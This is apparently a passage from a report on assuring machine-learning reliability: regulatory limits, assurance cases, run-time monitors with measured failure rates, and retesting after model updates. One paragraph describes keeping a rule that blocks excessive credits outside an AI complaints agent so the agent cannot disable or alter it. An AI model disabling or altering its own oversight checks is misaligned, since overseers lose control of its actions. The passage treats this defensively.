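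Corso notes that limits in aviation can be as low as one failure in a billion hours, which is far too low to verify by testing alone. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, has written guidance for machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's definition of an operational design domain: the conditions, such as place, environment and time of day, under which a learned component is designed to work. This definition covers the operating conditions but does not set a limit on the failure rate within them. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers safety and AI and calls for a reasoned safety argument.

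Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no numerical limit. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

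What counts as appropriate will depend heavily on technical standards, which researchers already find too vague. Hamdani and colleagues screened 3,628 search results and kept 33 papers on the quality of AI-based software, published between January 2020 and January 2026. In 13 of them, the main complaint is about existing quality models. One criticizes ISO/IEC 25059 as incomplete without metrics and thresholds, another for lacking specific methods to test its key characteristics, and another for leaving gaps in its coverage of the AI Act's requirements.

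The share of papers making this complaint, 13 of 33, probably overstates how common it is. The search terms included "quality model" and "quality assessment", which favour papers that propose new quality models, and those papers have to find fault with the existing ones. A general standard also can't set one threshold for products as different as garden benches and brake parts. The lack of test methods is more serious, because two suppliers can then both report "robustness" figures that nobody can compare. Most of the proposed remedies are at an early stage. Only three of the 33 papers evaluate a proposal in a controlled setting, and only two contribute a tool.

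CSET advises standard-setters to decide for each use which aspects of reliability matter and how to test them, and warns against prescribing a single test procedure.

### Assurance cases

Engineers who have to justify a system as a whole often write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use. A claim at the top rests on smaller claims, and these rest on tests, analyses or records. Dong and colleagues set out such a framework for systems with learned parts. At the foundry, it might work like this:

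1. Engineers search for hazards with guide words such as "no", "late" and "reverse". Asking what happens if the classifier's output is reversed leads to a cracked casting in a customer's brake.
2. They decide how much risk is acceptable, for example no more than with the people the system replaces. Suppose human inspectors used to let out 20 defective castings per million.
3. They draw a fault tree, which traces the accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and work out how often each part may fail. If the second check independently misses 1% of defects, the classifier may release 2,000 defective castings per million.
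4. They test the classifier against this target. It releases 500 per million, so it passes.

If the second check can't detect a tenth of the classifier's misses, the classifier is allowed to release only about 183 per million, and it exceeds that limit. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the two checks fail independently, which none of the classifier's scores measure. This is a good reason to write the argument down, because independence then becomes a claim that needs evidence, and a reviewer who finds none can reject the case. An assurance case can also combine test results with other evidence, such as the physical reason why a pressure test doesn't depend on the lamps.

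The objection is that the people who write the argument usually also choose the evidence, so a danger they never thought of is missing from both. In Dong and colleagues' template, for example, the argument about the classifier depends on the rigour of their cell-based reliability model, so it omits any errors in empty cells that the model misses.

An outside reviewer may notice cracks near the rim that the foundry's labels miss. The draft of IEC 61508 sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and audit a system. But even independent reviewers will miss those cracks if they rely on the foundry's labels.

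### Run-time monitors and a simple fallback

An assurance case is easier to defend if the system's safety doesn't depend on the learned component alone. A run-time monitor checks the component or its inputs during use and switches to a fallback when it detects a problem. In a Simplex design, a simple, verifiable safety layer guards the complex machine-learning layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies this design to self-driving vehicles. Its formal guarantee assumes that the safety layer never fails within the conditions it was verified for, and that certain failures are independent.

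Simple safety layers tend to be overcautious. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore lets the safety layer use the machine-learning layer's lane detection to distinguish an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane from a less urgent one in the next lane. This reintroduces some dependence on machine learning, but the paper proves that the original guarantee still holds if the function the safety layer borrows is independent and the vehicle needs it for safe driving anyway.

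The foundry's spring-loaded gate is a simple fallback that sends castings to the bench by default, but the foundry has no equally simple way to tell when the classifier has missed a crack. A short program can check that a picture is bright enough, but if one could recognize the missed cracks, the foundry wouldn't need a classifier. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision in general has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, which is why developers have turned to monitors that also learn from data.

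Three monitors were tested on a small network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first compares the aircraft's position and angle, measured by other sensors, with the permitted approach. The second checks whether the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges lie within the usual range of the training pictures. The third examines the network's internal values and rejects a detection if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections. The test set had 2,212 computer-generated pictures. The last column was calculated from the published figures.

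| Monitor | Errors that got through | Correct results rejected | Errors that would get through if the same number of pictures were rejected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 15.6% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Picture statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the network's errors, but they did so by rejecting 41% of all pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught nearly as many errors. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% of all pictures without monitors. A pilot would therefore have little reason to trust the network more on an accepted picture than on an unmonitored one.

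The monitors' separate gains nearly add up, which Dario and colleagues see as a sign that the monitors complement each other. The gains from three monitors that rejected pictures at random would come slightly closer to adding up. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms make the current monitors unsuitable for safety-critical use. The most selective monitor, which examines internal values, wrongly rejected 6.6% of pictures. At that rate, the foundry would send an extra 660 of every 10,000 castings to a bench that has room for ten.

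The second experiment by Dario and colleagues is direct evidence that a network and its monitor can fail on the same pictures. Under the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of pictures, and the monitor of internal values caught only about one error in 17. They explain that this monitor depends on the network it supervises, so a disturbance that affects one affects the other. The monitor of picture statistics doesn't use the network, and it caught every error under this noise, but only by rejecting every picture. With a medium frosted blur, however, it caught less than a sixth of the errors.

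Monitors are still worth having where a simple rule can prevent the worst outcome. An ordinary program can stop the foundry's complaints agent from issuing a ruinous credit by blocking any credit larger than the contract allows, whatever the agent's reasons. This rule would not stop the agent from wrongly refusing a credit. Pan and colleagues want such checks to sit outside the agent, where it can't disable or alter them.

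### Why an update voids earlier evidence

Pan and colleagues treat test results as evidence about one exact configuration. They want the team to document any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow and retest whatever it affects. A new form letter in the complaints agent may require very little retesting, but retraining the model means retesting nearly everything that depends on it.

Equal accuracy doesn't make two versions interchangeable. If the old and new classifiers are each wrong on 500 castings in 10,000, with no overlap, they disagree on 1,000. The second check may fail to catch a tenth of the old version's misses and half of the new one's. The monitor of internal values also has to be rebuilt, because its ranges come from the old network. Corso and his colleagues warn that any metric developers don't measure when selecting a model could take a wide range of values. A team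 that approves an update on accuracy alone could therefore fail to notice that calibration or robustness has worsened.

For each new version, the foundry can keep its hazard analysis, its tests of the gate and its log of how often each lighting condition occurs. It can also reuse its labelled test pictures if nobody has trained on them or used them to choose between versions. It can't carry over the measured failure rate, so the count of failure-free castings restarts from zero.

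Evidence can also stop applying while the component stays the same, for instance when the metal supplier changes the alloy. The foundry therefore needs someone to compare current operating conditions with the stated ones, and an expiry date for the evidence in case a change goes unnoticed.

A component that retrained itself every night would need a new reliability claim after each retraining. Corso and his colleagues exclude such systems from their study, and note that engineers must either reassess them after every change or obtain a guarantee for the adaptation process. The foundry could try the second option by specifying the retraining procedure and a test in advance, and putting a new version on the line only after it passes that test on fresh castings. But each additional test adds another chance that a bad version will pass. If twelve monthly versions all had failure rates just above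 1 in 1,000, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed a test at 95% confidence. To keep that chance at 5% over the year, the foundry would have to require about 5,450 failure-free castings from each version instead of 2,995.
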